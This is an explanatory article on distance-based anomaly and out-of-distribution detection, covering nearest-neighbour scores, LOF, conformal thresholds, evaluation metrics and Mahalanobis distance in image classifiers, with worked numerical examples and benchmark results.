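# Distance from training data as a signal of novelty in anomaly detection

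## What a distance-based detector measures and what its alarm is for

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that differ markedly from what is normal, such as a fraudulent card payment, a cracked part on an assembly line, or a pump that has begun to overheat. Usually there is no good collection of anomalies to learn from, because faults are rare, producing them on purpose is expensive, and new ones may not resemble those already seen. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard solution, which is to model only the normal data and treat whatever deviates from the model as suspect.

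A distance-based detector stores examples of normal data, called the reference set, and computes how far each new input lies from them. This distance, or some function of it, is the anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual inputs. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. An input can be a single number, a row in a table, or a feature vector, which is the list of numbers a neural network uses internally to represent an image or a sentence.

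Ruff and colleagues formally define an anomaly as any input x for which p(x) ≤ τ, where p is the probability density of normal data and τ is a small cut-off. In practice p is almost always unknown, so detectors use distance instead, on the assumption that an input in a low-density region has few normal examples nearby. The definition also requires most normal data to be concentrated in a small region of the space of possible inputs. Anomalies can be anywhere outside that region.

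### Outliers, out-of-distribution inputs and new situations

Ruff and colleagues use cats to illustrate several kinds of low-probability input. If the normal data are pictures of cats, a LaPerm, a rare breed, is an outlier, meaning an unusual member of the same distribution. A dog comes from a different distribution. A breed that emerged after the pictures were collected is a novelty, because the distribution of cats has changed and the model of normality needs updating. An engineer might discard the outlier as noise, investigate the dog and add the new breed to the reference set. The distance score doesn't help choose between these responses, because all three inputs can lie equally far from the stored pictures.

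An out-of-distribution input is one drawn from a different distribution than the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the correct labels stay the same, from semantic shift, where the inputs are different things, such as members of a class absent from training. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. For such a system, rain, low sun or a new camera produces covariate shift, because it changes how the runway looks but not its correct label. A kind of object that never appeared in the training images produces semantic shift.

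The distinction matters because the two kinds of shift usually call for opposite responses. A good classifier should still give the right answer in the rain, but none of its possible answers is right for a class it wasn't trained on. Most research therefore aims to flag only semantic shift. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as medical images, where a cautious designer may want the model to reject anything that deviates from the training data. Flagging new classes while tolerating changes of appearance is hard. When *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, tested both demands together, every then-current method had serious trouble.

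### A worked example with five temperatures

Suppose a thermometer in a machine room gave readings of 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24 degrees during normal operation, and these are the reference set. The anomaly score of a new reading is its nearest-neighbour distance, which is the distance to the closest stored reading. A reading of 23.4 is closest to 23, so it scores 0.4. A reading of 30 is closest to 24, so it scores 6.

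Now the sensor jams at 22. Every reading it sends matches a stored one, so every reading scores 0, the lowest possible score, however hot the room gets. Ruff and colleagues call this a collective anomaly, a series that is abnormal even though each value in it is normal by itself. No choice of threshold will catch it. Comparing a different quantity would help. If the detector stored the difference between the highest and lowest reading in each hour, and normal hours had differences of 1 to 3 degrees, the jammed sensor would show a difference of 0 and score 1.

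The reference set can also be wrong. If a spurious reading of 30 is stored among the temperatures, the next reading of 30 also scores 0. Measuring the distance to the second-closest stored reading fixes this case, because that distance is again 6, but it slightly raises the scores of ordinary readings (to 0.6 for the reading of 23.4).

### From a score to an alarm

Whether 0.4 is a high score depends on what normal readings usually score. The stored readings cannot settle that, because each of them lies at distance 0 from itself. The detector needs further normal readings, held out from the reference set. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, set out the calculation. For a new input, count the held-out scores that are at least as high as the new score, and compute

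p = (count + 1) / (number of held-out scores + 1).

Suppose there are 19 held-out readings, six of which score 0.4 or more, and the highest score is 0.8. The reading of 23.4 then has p = 7/20 = 0.35, which is unremarkable, and the reading of 30 has p = 1/20 = 0.05. A detector that raises an alarm whenever p is at most 0.05 in effect has a threshold of 0.8, and it raises a false alarm on at most 5% of normal readings. If the new reading is normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it ranks highest one time in twenty. A useless score would give the same false-alarm rate, but the detector would miss the faults.

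The argument does depend on exchangeability, meaning that the held-out readings and a new normal reading are interchangeable, so their order doesn't matter. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that data collected over time often break this condition. Room temperatures would break it because each reading resembles the one before. What normal data look like can also change over time, which is called concept drift, so a threshold set in March may be wrong by July.

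Even when the condition holds, the 5% is an average over all the held-out sets an engineer might have collected, and the rate for the one actually collected can differ. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows how large the difference can be. With 100 held-out examples and a target of 10%, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 91) distribution, so the chance that it exceeds 15% is about one in eighteen. With 1,600 examples, a rate above even 12% is very unlikely. Strict targets also need many examples because p can never fall below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of held-out scores, so a target of 0.1% needs at least 999.

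Even rates this low can produce frequent false alarms. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), which describes a detector of attacks on monitored systems, uses a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on data sampled every ten seconds, which gives a false alarm roughly every three hours. An operator also cares how many of the alarms are real. Suppose 10,000 normal readings and 20 faulty ones pass through a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It raises about 500 false alarms and at most 20 true ones, so at least 96% of the alarms are false. Lowering the rate reduces the false alarms but also misses some of the faults. Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend procedures that control the share of alarms that are false directly, by making the cut-off on p depend on how many inputs the detector has tested and how many look suspicious. In this example, such a procedure would need roughly 10,000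 held-out readings before it could flag the 20 faults while keeping that share at 5%.

### Reading AUROC, AUC-PR and FPR95

Researchers often compare detectors using a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. Suppose four normal readings score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and two faulty readings score 0.5 and 6. There are eight ways to pair a faulty reading with a normal one. The faulty reading scores higher in seven of them, all except 0.5 against 0.7, so AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

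AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve. It summarizes precision, the share of alarms that are real, as the threshold falls and the detector catches more faults. In the same example, the highest score belongs to a fault, so precision starts at 1. To catch the second fault, the detector must also flag the normal reading of 0.7, and precision falls to 2/3. The average of the two precisions, 0.83, is a common estimate of the area.

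Suppose there are ten times as many normal readings, with the same spread of scores. AUROC stays at 0.875 because it does not change with the share of anomalies, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes. But catching the second fault now brings ten false alarms, so precision at that threshold drops to 2/12 and AUC-PR falls to 0.58. The AUC-PR expected from random guessing also falls, from 0.33 to about 0.05, so an AUC-PR means little without the share of anomalies in the test data.

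For this reason many researchers prefer AUC-PR when anomalies are rare, and Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue for this choice in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the general rule in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They prove that AUROC weights all false alarms equally, while AUC-PR divides the false-alarm rate at each threshold by the share of all inputs scoring above it, which gives the most weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. They argue that the choice should depend on whether those mistakes matter most, and that rarity alone is not a reason to prefer AUC-PR. For an alarm, those mistakes often do matter most, because staff with limited time look at the highest scores first.

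FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better. If the detector accepts 19 of 20 normal inputs and 3 of 10 out-of-distribution ones, its FPR95 is 0.3. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) follows this convention. Other papers, such as *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), use the same name for the share of normal inputs that set off an alarm when the detector catches 95% of the anomalies, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

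Their results also show how much the three measures can differ for one detector, which may look ready for use by its AUROC but not by its false alarm rate. With one unfamiliar image to every five normal ones, a simple detector based on a classifier's confidence reached an AUROC of 0.893 and an AUC-PR of 0.592, but catching 95% of the unfamiliar images meant false alarms on 34.9% of the normal ones.

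### Why an alarm might make a system more robust

A trained model returns an output for every input of the right format. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a food classifier will assign a selfie to some category of food. The model's confidence is not much of a safeguard, because neural networks tend to give confident predictions on anomalous inputs too, as Hendrycks and colleagues note. Testing before release covers only the kinds of input somebody thought to test.

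A distance-based alarm can act as a filter in front of such a model. If the score is below the threshold, the model answers. If it is above, the system abstains, takes a safe action (such as slowing a vehicle) or asks a person. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call this novelty rejection and list some of the things it might catch: broken sensors, drift, inputs that an attacker has built to mislead the model, and situations missing from the training set. The filter works with any model without retraining it, and its designer does not have to foresee the particular fault. If the filter helps, the system makes fewer errors on the inputs it still answers, with the drawback that it leaves the others unanswered.

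Such a filter does not catch ambiguous inputs, which resemble many training examples with conflicting labels. It is also only one component of a safe system. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, lists sensor data, data flow and the model's inferences among the other things that need monitoring.

The argument rests on two assumptions. One is that unfamiliar inputs land far from the reference set. The jammed thermometer is a counterexample, and Ruff and colleagues give a less obvious one from images, a white cat that is closer, pixel by pixel, to a dog than to other cats. Feature vectors are meant to fix this by placing similar objects close together. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the fix is incomplete, because having a distant feature vector in a classifier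 is not the same as being out-of-distribution, and that some errors remain however large the model or its training set.

The other assumption is that the model errs more often on unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It was right on 93.7% of the original test images. As they raised the brightness in three steps, accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, so the assumption holds on average here. But an alarm that rejected every image at the first step would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one, and an alarm that accepted every original image would miss the 6.3% that the classifier got wrong. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches, not by how well it separates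 familiar from unfamiliar inputs. They apply this to semantic shift too, where the correct label is not among the model's possible outputs. Every answer is then an error, so rejecting such an input never discards a correct one. But the model still makes errors on familiar inputs, and the alarm catches a new class only if that class lies far enough from the training data to set it off.

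## Nearest-neighbour distance and local density in tables of numbers

The thermometer gave one number at a time, but most monitored systems produce a table, with a row for each moment or item and a column for each measurement. Each row of temperature, pressure and vibration readings from a pump is a point in three dimensions. The usual distance between two points is Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each column. Columns with large numbers dominate the sum. If pressure is in pascals, a difference of 100 pascals, about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, counts for more than a difference of 50 degrees. Engineers therefore normally rescale the columns first, often to a standard deviation of 1 in the normal data. The choice of scale largely determines which points count as far away.

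### Scoring by the k-th neighbour or by the average of k

With the five temperatures, measuring the distance to the second-closest reading protected the detector from a single spurious reading of 30. *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets* (Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim, 2000) proposed the general form, which scores each point by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. It improved on a definition by Knorr and Ng, who called a point an outlier if no more than k others lay within a fixed distance of it. The user had to find that distance by trial and error, and the definition gave no ranking, so a point with no neighbours counted the same as one with a few. With the k-th-neighbour distance, the user chooses k and the number of top-ranked points to inspect.

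Ramaswamy and colleagues searched a single table for outliers, so the reference set was the table itself, including any anomalies. A system that flags unusual new inputs usually compares each one with separate rows believed to be normal. The score is calculated the same way in both settings, but undetected anomalies in the reference set are a much bigger concern in the first.

The search can be slow because comparing every row of a 100,000-row table with every other means calculating about five billion distances. Ramaswamy and colleagues avoided most of this work by grouping nearby rows, calculating the smallest and largest score any row in a group could have, and discarding groups that could not contain a top outlier. On their data, this was more than ten times faster than the simpler methods. Scoring a new input takes only one pass through the reference set, which is manageable if the set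 is small, as it is for streaming detectors that search a moving window of recent rows.

A common variant takes the average distance to all k nearest neighbours. Suppose the five stored rows closest to a new input lie at distances 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 5. With k = 5, the k-th-neighbour score is 5 and the average is 1.24. The distances alone aren't enough to determine which score is better. The higher score is better if the four close rows are old faults that nobody noticed, and the lower score is better if they are a small but legitimate group, such as readings from the one night a year when the pump runs in reverse.

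### Why ranking by distance is ranking by density

The formal definition of an anomaly was an input where the density of normal data is low. The distance to the k-th neighbour gives a simple estimate of that density:

estimated density at x = k / (n V r^d)

The density at x can be estimated from r, the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour among the n stored rows. In a table with d columns, a ball of radius r around x has volume V r^d, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions (2 for one column, π for two, 4π/3 for three). The ball contains k of the n rows, so it holds about k/n of the probability. Dividing this share by the volume gives the density estimate k/(n V r^d).

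With k = 1 and five stored temperatures, the reading of 23.4 has r = 0.4 and an estimated density of 1 / (5 × 2 × 0.4) = 0.25 per degree. The reading of 30 has r = 6 and an estimated density of about 0.017 per degree. Since k, n, V and d are the same for every input, the estimate falls whenever r rises. Ranking inputs from the largest r to the smallest therefore ranks them from the lowest estimated density to the highest, and a threshold on r is equivalent to a threshold on estimated density.

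The estimate treats the density as roughly constant inside the ball. A small k keeps the ball small but makes the estimate depend on where a few rows happen to fall, while a large k smooths out both this noise and real detail. Because r is raised to the power d, doubling it halves the estimated density with one column but divides it by 1,024 with ten. A modest error in distance can therefore produce a very large error in density, although the exponent doesn't change the ranking of the rows.

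### The local outlier factor

A single threshold on distance works badly when normal data are dense in some places and sparse in others. Suppose a machine has two normal modes, with stored readings spaced 0.1 apart from 0 to 1 in the first and 2 apart from 10 to 30 in the second. A new reading of 1.8 is 0.8 from the nearest stored reading in the first mode, or eight times the usual gap there.

With k = 2, the new reading scores 0.9, the distance to its second-nearest neighbour. Readings inside the loose cluster score 2, and those at its ends score 4. Any threshold low enough to flag the new reading would therefore also flag the entire loose cluster. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) proved that Knorr and Ng's definition has the same problem, using clusters of 400 and 100 points. No setting flags a point just outside the dense cluster without also flagging points in the sparse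 one.

Their solution, the local outlier factor or LOF, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. It takes three steps. The first defines the reachability distance from a point p to a neighbour o:

reach(p, o) = the larger of (distance from p to o) and (distance from o to its own k-th neighbour)

When p is far from o, this is just the distance between them. When p is very close to o, the second term sets a floor, which stops small accidents of position from producing huge densities. The local density of p is then the inverse of the average reachability distance from p to its k nearest neighbours, and the LOF is a ratio:

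LOF(p) = (average local density of p's k nearest neighbours) / (local density of p)

The new reading at 1.8 has its two nearest neighbours at 1.0 and 0.9. Their second neighbours are 0.2 and 0.1 away, so the reachability distances are the plain distances, 0.8 and 0.9, which average 0.85. The readings at 1.0 and 0.9 each have an average reachability distance of 0.15, so the LOF of the new reading is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. In the middle of the loose cluster, every reachability distance is 2 for both a reading and its neighbours, so the LOF is exactly 1. At the ends of both clusters, the LOF reaches 1.25. Any threshold between 1.25 and 5.7 therefore flags the new reading and none of the stored ones.

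A reading at 9.2 also lies 0.8 from the nearest stored reading, but that stored reading belongs to the loose cluster, where such a distance is ordinary, so the LOF is only 1.13.

Breunig and colleagues proved that the LOF is close to 1 for every point deep inside an evenly spaced cluster. For any point p, the limits on the LOF depend on two groups of reachability distances. The first group runs from p to its neighbours, and the second from those neighbours to their own neighbours. The LOF is at least the smallest distance in the first group divided by the largest in the second, and at most the largest in the first divided by the smallest in the second. For the reading at 1.8, these limits are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and 0.9/0.1 = 9.

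Breunig and colleagues recommend a k of at least 10, because with fewer neighbours some points in perfectly uniform data have a LOF well above 1. k also determines how large a group can be and still count as anomalous. In one of their examples, with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points, the group of 10 stood out strongly for k between 10 and 35, and the group of 35 began to stand out only at k = 45. The LOF can rise and fall as k grows, so they suggest computing it for a range of k values and keeping the maximum.

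Duplicates also cause problems, because a row identical to at least k other stored rows can have reachability distances that are all zero, and so an infinite density. A jammed sensor, for example, would add such duplicates to a reference set. Breunig and colleagues propose counting only neighbours at distinct positions.

### Tests and guarantees for nearest-neighbour scores

Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, tested these scores and then studied when they provably work. Like Ramaswamy and colleagues, they looked for anomalies within unlabelled tables. They mainly compared the scores with the isolation forest, which splits the data at random values of random columns and gives a high score to points that end up alone after few splits.

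Gu and colleagues tested detectors on more than 20,000 benchmarks, which other researchers had built to vary in difficulty and in how tightly the anomalies cluster. They counted a failure whenever a detector's AUROC was not significantly better than chance. The isolation forest failed least often, on 55.2% of the benchmarks, followed by the average distance to k neighbours at 56.5%, the k-th-neighbour distance at 58.3% and LOF at 60.2%. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the normal data, failed on 72.2%. The simple scores did well compared with the other methods, but every method failed on more than half of the benchmarks, which were deliberately hard.

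On 23 real tables, the isolation forest and the plain distance scores showed no statistically significant difference, while LOF did worse. On a table of breast tumour measurements, LOF's AUROC was 0.38, worse than random guessing, while the average distance reached 0.98. A constructed example suggests that this happens because LOF misses some anomalies that form their own cluster away from the normal data, where each has close neighbours of similar density. The plain distance scores caught such clusters but missed anomalies like the reading at 1.8, which LOF is designed to find.

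The choice between the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour and the average distance to the k nearest also mattered on some tables. On a table of handwritten digits, the k-th distance reached an AUROC of 0.84 and the average only 0.54. Clustered anomalies would also explain this gap, because the average includes the short distances between anomalies in the same cluster.

In their theoretical analysis, Gu and colleagues treat both scores as versions of one quantity. They raise the distances to the k nearest neighbours to a power q, average them, and take the q-th root. With q = 1 this is the average distance, and as q grows without limit it approaches the distance to the k-th neighbour. They assume that a share ε of the n rows are anomalies, that normal and anomalous rows occupy separate regions with a gap between them, and that normal data are denser away from the edge of their region.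 If k/n is greater than ε and the interior is dense enough for the size of the gap, every normal row in the interior scores lower than every anomaly, so only normal rows near the edge can outrank an anomaly.

The condition on k/n is needed because anomalies can be each other's nearest neighbours. If 50 of 1,000 rows are identical faults, then at k = 40 each fault has a score of zero, however far the group lies from everything else. The spurious temperature of 30 is a smaller example of the same problem. If the reference set contains very few anomalies, k can be much smaller.

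Gu and colleagues also bound the error from using a finite sample. For rows already in the table, the error shrinks roughly as the square root of (log n)/n, regardless of the number of columns. For arbitrary new inputs, which an alarm must be able to handle, the bound grows with the number of columns, so the same guarantee needs more data. None of these results apply to anomalies inside the normal region. The jammed thermometer's steady 22 degrees violates the assumption of a gap, so a larger sample would not help detect it.

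### Why distances become alike in many columns

If two points have d coordinates drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the difference between them in each column has mean 0 and variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. Adding up d columns gives a squared distance with mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d). The standard deviation divided by the mean is √(2/d), which is about 0.45 with 10 columns and 0.045 with 1,000. With 1,000 columns, nearly all pairs of points are about 45 units apart, give or take 1, so the nearest neighbour is not much nearer than any other point, an effect called distance concentration.

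Having many columns can hide an anomaly. Suppose a faulty row is normal except for one column, where it is off by 5 standard deviations. The fault adds 25 to the row's average squared distance from a stored row. Squared distances between normal rows have a standard deviation of 8.9 with 10 columns, so an increase of 25 is conspicuous, but with 1,000 columns the standard deviation is 89, and the same increase is too small to stand out.

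Suppose instead that the faulty row is off by half a standard deviation in every column. With 10 columns, the fault adds 2.5 to the squared distance, too little to notice against a spread of 8.9. With 1,000 columns, it adds 250, nearly three times the spread of 89. The extra columns make this fault easier to find because each one adds a little evidence.

*A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data* (Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel, 2012) makes this distinction, objecting that the common complaint about a "curse of dimensionality" combines separate problems, including distance concentration and irrelevant columns that conceal the relevant ones. It argues that the irrelevant columns cause the harm and that a large number of columns is not a problem in itself. The arithmetic for the 1,000-column table supports this view, since distances are equally concentrated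 for both faults but only the fault confined to a single column goes undetected. Irrelevant directions cause similar trouble in the feature vectors of neural networks.

Gu and colleagues compared the detectors on six tables with between 30 and 4,970 columns, with these results for AUROC:

| Table | Columns | Isolation forest | Average distance to k neighbours | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cancer | 30 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
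| ionosphere | 33 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| madelon | 500 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| isolet | 617 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| letter | 617 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| gisette | 4,970 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

All three methods do worse on the wide tables, but the number of columns doesn't explain the pattern by itself. Every method is close to guessing on Madelon, which has fewer columns than isolet but is an artificial table in which 480 of the 500 columns are noise. The isolation forest has an additional problem on wide tables, because it splits on one random column at a time and may never split on the relevant ones. But six tables that differ in many other ways are weak evidence, and they don't show how much of the loss is due to irrelevant columns.

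### Hubs

Wide tables also tend to contain hubs, which are rows that appear among the k nearest neighbours of very many other rows. Each row has a list of k nearest neighbours, so a row appears in k lists on average. Most rows are near that average when the table has few columns, but when it has many, a few rows can appear in a large share of the lists while many rows appear in none.

Hubs arise because some points lie slightly closer to the centre of the data. With 1,000 Gaussian columns, about one stored row in fifty is central enough that its average squared distance to other points is 1,911 or less, compared with 2,000 for a typical row. That difference of at least 89 is larger than the spread of about 75 in the squared distances from such a row to the others. In a table with two columns, a row at the edge usually has neighbours much closer to it than the central rows are. With 1,000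 columns no row has close neighbours, so a small difference in distance is enough to put the same central rows on many neighbour lists.

An input's nearest neighbour may therefore be a poor indicator of which normal rows it resembles. If a hub is a bad row included in the reference set by mistake, it can lower the scores of many inputs. Normal rows far from the centre are distant even from their nearest neighbours, so they are more likely to cause false alarms. LOF doesn't necessarily fix this, because it compares an outlying normal row with hubs, whose local density is higher. A larger k makes the score depend less on any one hub, but many of the added neighbours will also be hubs.

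### How the classical scores compare in 2026

For several years the standard benchmark for tables was ADBench, a collection of 57 datasets published in 2022, and nearest-neighbour distance did very well on it. In 2024 a new method, DTE, took first place. It borrows from diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, and estimates how much noise would turn a normal row into the one being scored. Second place went to the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, a method from 2000. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) showed mathematically that DTE's best version ranks inputs exactly as the average squared distance to the k nearest neighbours does, which makes it nearly the same method as the runner-up.

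Ding and colleagues conclude that ADBench mostly contains anomalies that look like Gaussian noise added to every column, the kind that distance over all columns finds best. They infer this indirectly, from which methods succeed rather than from inspecting the anomalies. Their conclusion fits the arithmetic above, where distance revealed a fault spread over all the columns but not a fault in one column.

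The same caution applies to newer results on ADBench. In *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026) passed rows through a single neural network layer with random, untrained weights and scored the output by Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean relative to how much normal data vary in each direction. On 47 of the ADBench datasets, this method had a mean AUROC of 0.864, the highest of the methods they compared, including detectors with trained networks. If the anomalies in these datasets stand out in most columns, a detector can score well with little learning.

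MacrOData is a much larger replacement, with 2,446 datasets in three parts. OddBench has 790 real tables with labelled faults, frauds, attacks and the like. OvRBench has 856 real tables in which one class counts as normal and the others as anomalies. SynBench has 800 artificial tables. The detectors see only normal rows in training, as an alarm would. Ding and colleagues compared 14 methods, averaging the results of the classical ones over several settings (for the k-th-neighbour distance, values of k from 5 to 100). The table gives the average rank by AUC-PR for six of them, where 1 would mean first place on every dataset:

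| Method | All | OddBench | OvRBench | SynBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OutFormer (pretrained network) | 4.84 | 5.43 | 5.88 | 3.34 |
| Ensemble of Gaussian mixtures | 4.88 | 5.83 | 5.57 | 3.40 |
| Average squared distance to k neighbours | 6.12 | 5.91 | 5.94 | 6.47 |
| LOF | 6.20 | 6.86 | 6.97 | 4.92 |
| k-th-neighbour distance | 6.68 | 6.76 | 6.51 | 6.77 |
| DTE with a trained network | 6.78 | 7.64 | 7.26 | 5.58 |

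OutFormer is a foundation model, a network pretrained on many tables that can score a new one without further training. Across all the datasets, it is significantly better than every other method. It still uses a reference set, taking up to 1,000 normal rows along with the input, but it compares them in a way learned during pretraining instead of with a fixed distance formula. The Gaussian mixtures, from 2013, estimate density directly by fitting overlapping bell-shaped clusters. They perform nearly as well as OutFormer but run much more slowly.

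The lead of the newer models is smaller on real tables. By AUROC, the average squared distance ranks slightly better than OutFormer on OddBench (5.44 against 5.62), but the difference is not significant. The two are also level on OvRBench. Much of OutFormer's overall advantage comes from SynBench, whose artificial tables resemble such models' pretraining data. Four of the five people who created MacrOData also developed OutFormer, although they have published the data and individual results for others to check.

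Networks trained separately on each table did worse than the simple distances in most comparisons, partly because their results depend heavily on settings that nobody can tune without labelled anomalies. *ICLAD* (2026) summarizes earlier studies that also found no consistent advantage for deep models on tables. On OddBench, classical methods had a smaller lead on tables with more columns. Their average rank was 6.85, against 9.46 for deep methods, on tables with fewer than 100 columns, and 7.04 against 8.74 on tables with more than 100.

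All of these detectors perform far worse than a classifier trained with labels can. On both collections of real tables, a random forest trained on labelled anomalies consistently beat OutFormer. The comparison favours the forest, because Ding and colleagues kept only tables on which such a classifier could tell anomalies from normal rows. Still, the forest's results mean that the columns held enough information to find many of the anomalies the detectors missed. A classifier with labels can learn which columns matter, while Euclidean distance gives every rescaled column the same weight.

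## Distance inside an image classifier

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is also a row of numbers, with 3,072 columns, one for each colour value of each pixel. A detector could compare two pictures by the Euclidean distance between their rows, but a pixel column has no fixed meaning, because the same pixel may show a dog's ear in one picture and grass in the next.

In a greyscale picture of the same size, with black (0) and white (1) stripes one pixel wide, moving the stripes sideways by one pixel flips every pixel. The distance between the original and shifted pictures is √1024 = 32, the largest possible at this size. A blank grey picture, with every pixel at 0.5, is only 16 away from either, so by pixel distance the striped picture is closer to a blank one than to a slightly shifted copy of itself.

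Detectors compare feature vectors from a trained classifier, usually the inputs to its final layer. That layer calculates a weighted sum of the features for each class, and the softmax function turns the sums into class probabilities. Weighted sums can only separate classes with flat boundaries, so training pushes the earlier layers to put pictures of different classes in different regions of feature space. Details that don't help tell the classes apart, such as the exact position of a stripe, tend to affect the features less, but the features may also omit details that would reveal a new class.

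### Class means and a shared covariance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the best-known score of this kind. The detector passes all the training images through the classifier and averages the feature vectors of each class c to get a class mean μ_c. It then calculates one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much feature vectors vary around their own class mean, pooled over all classes. For a new image with feature vector z, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean:

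MD(z) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

If the features vary independently, the squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum of squared differences, each divided by the variance of that feature. Only the class means and one covariance matrix need to be stored, instead of the whole reference set. Pooling the classes to calculate that matrix is simple and also practical, because with 1,000 images per class and 2,048 features, a covariance matrix calculated from one class alone could not be inverted.

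Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance disagree in the following example. A classifier tells cats from dogs using two features. The first separates the animals, and the second reflects lighting. Cats have their mean at (−4, 0) and dogs at (4, 0). Within each class, the standard deviation is 1 in the first feature and 3 in the second. A dog in odd lighting lands at (4, 6), and a fox lands at (0, 0).

| Image | Euclidean distance to nearest mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
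|---|---|---|
| Dog in odd lighting, (4, 6) | 6 | 0²/1 + 6²/9 = 4 |
| Fox, (0, 0) | 4 | 4²/1 + 0²/9 = 16 |

Euclidean distance ranks the dog as more unusual than the fox. Mahalanobis distance reverses the order because lighting varies a lot among normal pictures and the first feature varies little.

The example also shows why Lee and colleagues preferred features to class probabilities. An image at (40, 0) is unlike any training picture, but it lies far on the dog side of the boundary, so the classifier would give it a higher probability of being a dog than it gives real dogs. Its squared Mahalanobis distance of 1,296 shows how far it is from the training data.

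Lee and colleagues justify the method by noting that if each class has a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the correct probabilities for the classes have exactly the softmax form. The squared terms in z are the same for every class and cancel, which leaves a weighted sum. But a classifier can have a softmax layer without having Gaussian features, and Lee and colleagues claim only that the features might be Gaussian.

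The main experiment used a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The unfamiliar images were house numbers from a dataset called SVHN. The classifier's highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.899 and an FPR95 of 67.5%, while Mahalanobis distance had 0.939 and 45.5%. The figures for Mahalanobis distance improved to 0.991 and 3.6% after altering each input slightly to bring it closer to its nearest class mean and combining distances from several layers of the network.

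The additions had settings that Lee and colleagues tuned using 1,000 of the unfamiliar images, which a real operator would rarely have. When they tuned with artificially manipulated training images instead, FPR95 rose from 3.6% to 24.2%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. The distance still detected unfamiliar images better than the class probability did in both cases, but much of the headline result depended on tuning with examples of those images.

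### Relative Mahalanobis distance

House numbers look nothing like animals and vehicles, so they are far out-of-distribution. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, studied near cases, such as showing CIFAR-10 images to a network trained on CIFAR-100. They split the distance into contributions from separate directions. The unfamiliar images lay clearly farther out than familiar ones in the 120 directions where the features varied most. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, which made up much of the total distance and obscured the difference.

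This is the same problem as the fault hidden in one column of a wide table. If the cats, dogs and foxes had 1,000 more features that varied in the same way for all three animals, the random variation in those features could easily hide the fox's high score on the one feature that separates the animals.

The remedy is to fit one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring their classes, and subtract the distance to it:

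RMD(z) = MD(z) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

Here μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance of the whole training set. In a direction where all classes have the same mean, Σ and Σ₀ agree, so its contributions to the two distances cancel. The feature that separates cats from dogs has an overall variance of 17 (1 within the classes plus 16 between them). The fox scores 16 − 0 = 16, and a typical dog scores 0 − 16/17 ≈ −0.94. The thousand extra features no longer affect either score.

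Ren and colleagues simulated data like these, with a single informative direction, and AUROC rose from 0.83 to 1. The gain was smaller on real images. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.810. With the datasets swapped, it rose from 0.885 to 0.897.

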